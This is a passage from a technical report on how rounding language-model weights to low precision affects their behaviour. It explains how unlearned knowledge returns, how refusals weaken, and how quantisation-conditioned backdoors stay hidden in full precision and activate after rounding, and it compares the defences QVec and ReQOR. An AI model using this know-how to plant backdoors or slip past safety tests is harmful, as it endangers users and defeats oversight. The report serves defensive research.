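Rounding doesn't change the number of neurons either, so their order could in principle still hold 714 kilobytes in Mistral 7B. Wood and Stringer suggest that someone could design a standard order for quantised weights. Shuffling the neurons of a 4-bit model is also harder for the defender, because weights that share a scale have to move together or be rounded again.

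Users who download a BF16 model and round it themselves erase any payload in the low-order bits. They don't get this protection if they download a file that a stranger has already rounded, because the stranger could have added a payload afterwards.

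## Can rounding change what a model does?

Rounding can bring back knowledge that developers tried to remove from a model, and it can activate harmful behaviour that somebody planted in it. Both are possible because many different full-precision models become the same model when rounded. A safety test on the original therefore doesn't cover the rounded version, which needs its own test. Repair methods stop most known attacks, but they work only if the original behaves well and the user has a copy of it.

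### Many models, one rounded version

With a step of 0.07, every weight between 0.245 and 0.315 rounds to 0.28. The four-weight node from the start of the report had a first weight of 0.31 and an output of 1.23. Changing only that weight to 0.25 lowers the output to 1.11. After rounding, the original and changed nodes are identical, and both output 1.19. Suppose the network raises an alarm whenever this output is above 1.15. With the changed weight, it raises the alarm only after rounding.

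By the earlier estimate, rounding a BF16 model to 4 bits discards about 7 unpredictable bits per weight. Each 4-bit value therefore stands for more than a hundred likely BF16 values, and a language model has billions of weights.

Most of these models behave almost alike, because small errors in random directions hardly change the loss. But training doesn't move weights in random directions. If somebody trains a model to change one behaviour and the weights hardly move, rounding may undo that change and leave the rest of the model nearly intact.

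### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or information about weapons, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. One common method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes that text less probable than it was in the original model. Both can ruin the model, so developers usually add a loss term that protects its performance on other text. They also use low learning rates, often 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

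The weights therefore move very little. If each weight moves by 0.005 and the rounding step is 0.07, the chance that a given weight crosses a rounding boundary is 0.005/0.07, or about 7 per cent, so about 93 per cent of the weights round to the same values as before.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what this does to language models. They used the MUSE benchmark, in which a model has to forget either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match. To protect other knowledge, some methods also trained the model on other text. The rest used a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's.

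| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At 8 bits, the models still seemed to have forgotten the novels. At 4 bits, three of the four recovered most of the text. Rounding can't have supplied the text, because the model trained without the novels didn't improve. Across the methods that protect other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge in full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits.

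Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty had reduced the model's score from 66.9 to 33.7 on related material it was meant to keep. At 4 bits the score rose to 51.3, almost the same as the original model's 50.5 after rounding. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, which choose the rounded values more carefully, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

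### Small changes don't simply vanish

Zhang and colleagues argue that the relapse happens because most weights round to the same values as in the original, which makes the two rounded models nearly the same. This can't be the full explanation, because the few weights that do cross a rounding boundary move by a whole step, so the average movement survives, as it does with a watermark spread over many weights.

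Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, provide evidence of this, although they favour the simpler explanation. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The typical changes to the weights were 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap between 4-bit values. One of the methods, gradient ascent, reduced accuracy from 76.3 to 26.0 per cent, about the level of guessing. If rounding to 4 bits had erased the changes, accuracy would have returned to nearly 76 per cent, but it rose only to 31.0.

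Rounding preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise to it, and some kinds of forgetting may tolerate that noise better than others. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning often leaves the weights in a narrow region where forgetting works, surrounded by weight values where the knowledge returns. When they plotted the loss around an unlearned model, it curved much more sharply for the forgotten text than for the retained text. This fits the earlier finding that sharp curvature makes models fragile, but the evidence comes from only one model.

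It is also uncertain how often rounding causes the relapse. Wang and colleagues' scores for the standard methods are identical to those from 2024, so they don't count as a second measurement. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues ran the same four methods on the same benchmark and mostly didn't see the relapse. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, the score for reciting the novels was 0.0 both before and after rounding to 4 bits. With NPO and the same penalty, the score fell from 51.4 to 38.7. The training settings were different, which probably explains the disagreement.

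### Making unlearning survive

Most of the proposed remedies make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, trains only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text, using a high learning rate. Wang and colleagues also train only selected layers, and they round the most sensitive rows of weights during unlearning so that the model adapts to the rounding.

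The table compares both methods on the news articles, with every model at 4 bits. The unlearning method is gradient ascent with a KL penalty.

| Model at 4 bits | Reciting the forgotten articles | Knowledge of the forgotten articles | Knowledge of other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Standard unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
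| Trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both methods bring the model close to one that never saw the articles, but they also remove knowledge it should have kept. SURE did worse damage in one version of the Harry Potter experiment, where it reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

Abitante and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two narrow trained matrices. This allows a learning rate at least ten times higher. Combined with NPO and training on other text, LoRA cut the 4-bit model's score for reciting the novels from 41.2 to 20.3 and raised its score on related material from 50.2 to 58.1. *QUAIL* (2026) instead adds a penalty when the unlearned model's outputs stay too close to the original's.

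Sadhu and colleagues select about 3 per cent of the weights, in the layers that most affect the unwanted answers. After training, they enlarge every change smaller than the smallest gap between 4-bit values. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3 to 43.0 per cent in full precision and to 39.0 per cent at 4 bits, while the MMLU score fell by only 3 points. Rounding did not undo the forgetting, but 39 per cent is still well above guessing. On Qwen3-8B, the same method reduced accuracy less, from 80.3 to 58.1 per cent at 4 bits.

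*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests another unlearning method on MUSE at 4 bits. After rounding, two of its four measures of remaining memory rose, by 4.7 and 9.4 points, and the other two fell. All four were then below, or within about a point of, the scores of a model that never saw the text.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, so rounding could weaken refusals in the same way. Even a tiny change could matter. Suppose rounding reduces how often a model refuses a request from 99 per cent to 98 per cent. If the refusal depends on a single token, the KL divergence at that token is only 0.003 nats, far below the median of 0.108 measured for 4-bit models. But the model complies twice as often, and someone who repeats the request 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least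 one answer, up from 63 per cent.

Rounding could just as easily make the model refuse more often, so developers have to measure the effect for each model and format. Much larger changes are possible when somebody has tampered with the model. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) studied four small language models that had been altered using other researchers' attack methods. In full precision, these models complied with between 0 and 15 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the model and the attack. After rounding, they complied with 78 to 92 per cent. These figures don't measure how rounding affects refusals in ordinary models.

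### Behaviour that appears only after rounding

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. In a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, that condition is rounding. The attacker publishes a full-precision model that passes the usual tests, and the harmful behaviour appears when a user rounds the weights. Rounding erases any data hidden in the low-order bits, but in this attack it triggers the harmful behaviour because those bits were suppressing it.

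Hong and colleagues demonstrated this for image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021). In *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), Yang, Tsai and Yu tested their attack on three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. After rounding to 4 bits, the classifiers assigned 97 to 98 per cent of images with the attacker's trigger pattern to the category the attacker had chosen.

Other researchers extended the attack to language models in 2024. Yang and colleagues also tested this version on a programming model with a billion weights. In full precision, 76.8 per cent of the code it wrote was secure. Rounding the weights to a 4-bit format reduced this to 3.4 per cent.

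This is consistent with the evidence that rounding is usually harmless. The curvature argument depends on rounding errors pointing in random directions, and an attacker can choose a model whose rounding errors don't.

### Testing the version that will run

The simplest defence is to test the rounded model in the format it will run in. Most tools for detecting backdoors examine the full-precision model, where this kind of backdoor is inactive. Testing in another format isn't enough either, because small differences in scaling or rounding can change whether the attack works. Sadhu and colleagues recommend that every unlearning study report the difference between the full-precision and 4-bit scores, which requires no new equipment.

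A test can reveal only the behaviour that its prompts trigger. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, a test with 150 random prompts has an 86 per cent chance of missing the misbehaviour, and a 95 per cent chance of catching it requires about 3,000 prompts. If the misbehaviour also depends on a secret phrase, random prompts will almost certainly miss it.

Comparing a model's answers to the same prompts before and after rounding can point to possible tampering, but ordinary 4-bit rounding also changes many answers. Seo and colleagues found that rounding changed the internal activations of tampered models more than those of clean ones. Seeing this difference required clean copies for comparison, which users normally don't have.

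### Repairing a model without knowing the attack

A user can also try to disable a possible backdoor before running the model. One simple way is to add random noise to the weights before rounding, so that some round to different values. In Seo and colleagues' tests on language models, attacks rarely worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. With 0.0001, some still succeeded almost half the time, and with 0.01 the models became much less capable.

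Yang and colleagues' method, QVec, moves each weight away from its rounded value and then rounds it again:

new weight = w − α × (Q(w) − w),

where Q(w) is the rounded weight and α sets the size of the move. For example, 0.31 rounds to 0.28. With α = 0.3, the weight moves to 0.319, which rounds to 0.35 instead. On an even grid, this sends about 23 per cent of the weights to the next allowed value, namely those that had the largest rounding errors. It also raises the mean squared rounding error by about a third.

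One version of Gemma-2B had been altered to insert a particular word into its answers. At 8 bits, QVec reduced how often the word appeared from 92.9 to 0.07 per cent, and the model's MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. In one 4-bit format, QVec was just as effective, but the MMLU score fell by 7 points, from 38.9 to 31.9. QVec worked less well on a model altered to refuse harmless requests, reducing refusals from 60.7 to 10.3 per cent in a different 4-bit format.

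Yang and colleagues' procedure for QVec tries several values of α and, among those that keep accuracy high enough, picks the one with the lowest attack success. A user can't measure attack success without examples of the attack, though Yang and colleagues say that QVec needs none. The method also relies on quantisation software that is trustworthy and always rounds the same weight to the same value.

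Seo and colleagues' method, ReQOR, uses the full-precision model as a guide to how the rounded one should behave. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the rounded model and records the inputs to each linear layer. It then computes what the original and the rounded weights each produce from the same inputs, which separates the layer's own error from errors in earlier layers. Finally, it finds the main directions of the differences and adds a correction:

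corrected output = rounded output + P × (original output − rounded output),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Two small matrices per layer can store the correction, so the user doesn't need the original weights when the model runs.

In three test cases, the attack succeeded between 18 and 89 per cent of the time. Using the 32 largest directions reduced this to zero, but with 32 random directions the attack still succeeded between 12 and 85 per cent of the time. The damage that activates these backdoors therefore seems to be concentrated in a few directions.

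The table compares several defences. The first two columns of figures are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and show the highest success rate among nine combinations of attack and behaviour, averaged over three number formats. The last column averages results from several models for a different kind of attack, which uses outliers to make other weights round to zero. QuantGuard, an earlier method, uses gradients to decide whether to round each weight up or down.

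| Version | Highest attack success | MMLU | Success of the outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.9% | 64.4 | 0% |
| Rounded, no defence | 88.2% | 60.7 | 68.2% |
| Random noise (0.001) | 3.6% | 60.2 | 58.7% |
| QVec (α = 0.3) | 4.2% | 55.2 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 3.8% | 61.1 | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 5.6% | 62.4 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 3.8% | 63.7 | 0.3% |

All these defences work about equally well against the older attacks, but QVec reduces accuracy far more, lowering MMLU by 4.9 to 11.4 points across the four models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to QVec, because Seo and colleagues used a single value of α for every model instead of searching for the best one. The defences differ more clearly against the outlier attack, which distorts the rounding grid, so a method that only chooses between neighbouring values on that grid may have no good value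 to choose.

Of the defences in the table, ReQOR has the highest MMLU scores, because it puts back part of what rounding removed. Restoring every direction increased the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The FP32 originals take up 9.74 gibibytes, so 16-bit versions would need only 4.87, and a user with that much memory could avoid low-bit rounding. The version that restores 32 directions is more practical, since it needs 2.90 gibibytes.

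ReQOR can't repair a model if the full-precision original already misbehaves. Seo and colleagues left out one case because the full-precision model complied with two thirds of the harmful requests. ReQOR also didn't remove every backdoor. Even with every direction restored, one attack still made the smallest model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests. None of the attacks was designed to evade ReQOR. It uses harmless prompts to find the differences, so an attacker who knew about it might be able to keep them small on those prompts.

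Noise, QVec and ReQOR all start from the full-precision weights, so they can't help someone who has downloaded only a rounded file. That person can still test the file, or look for the original and round it themselves.
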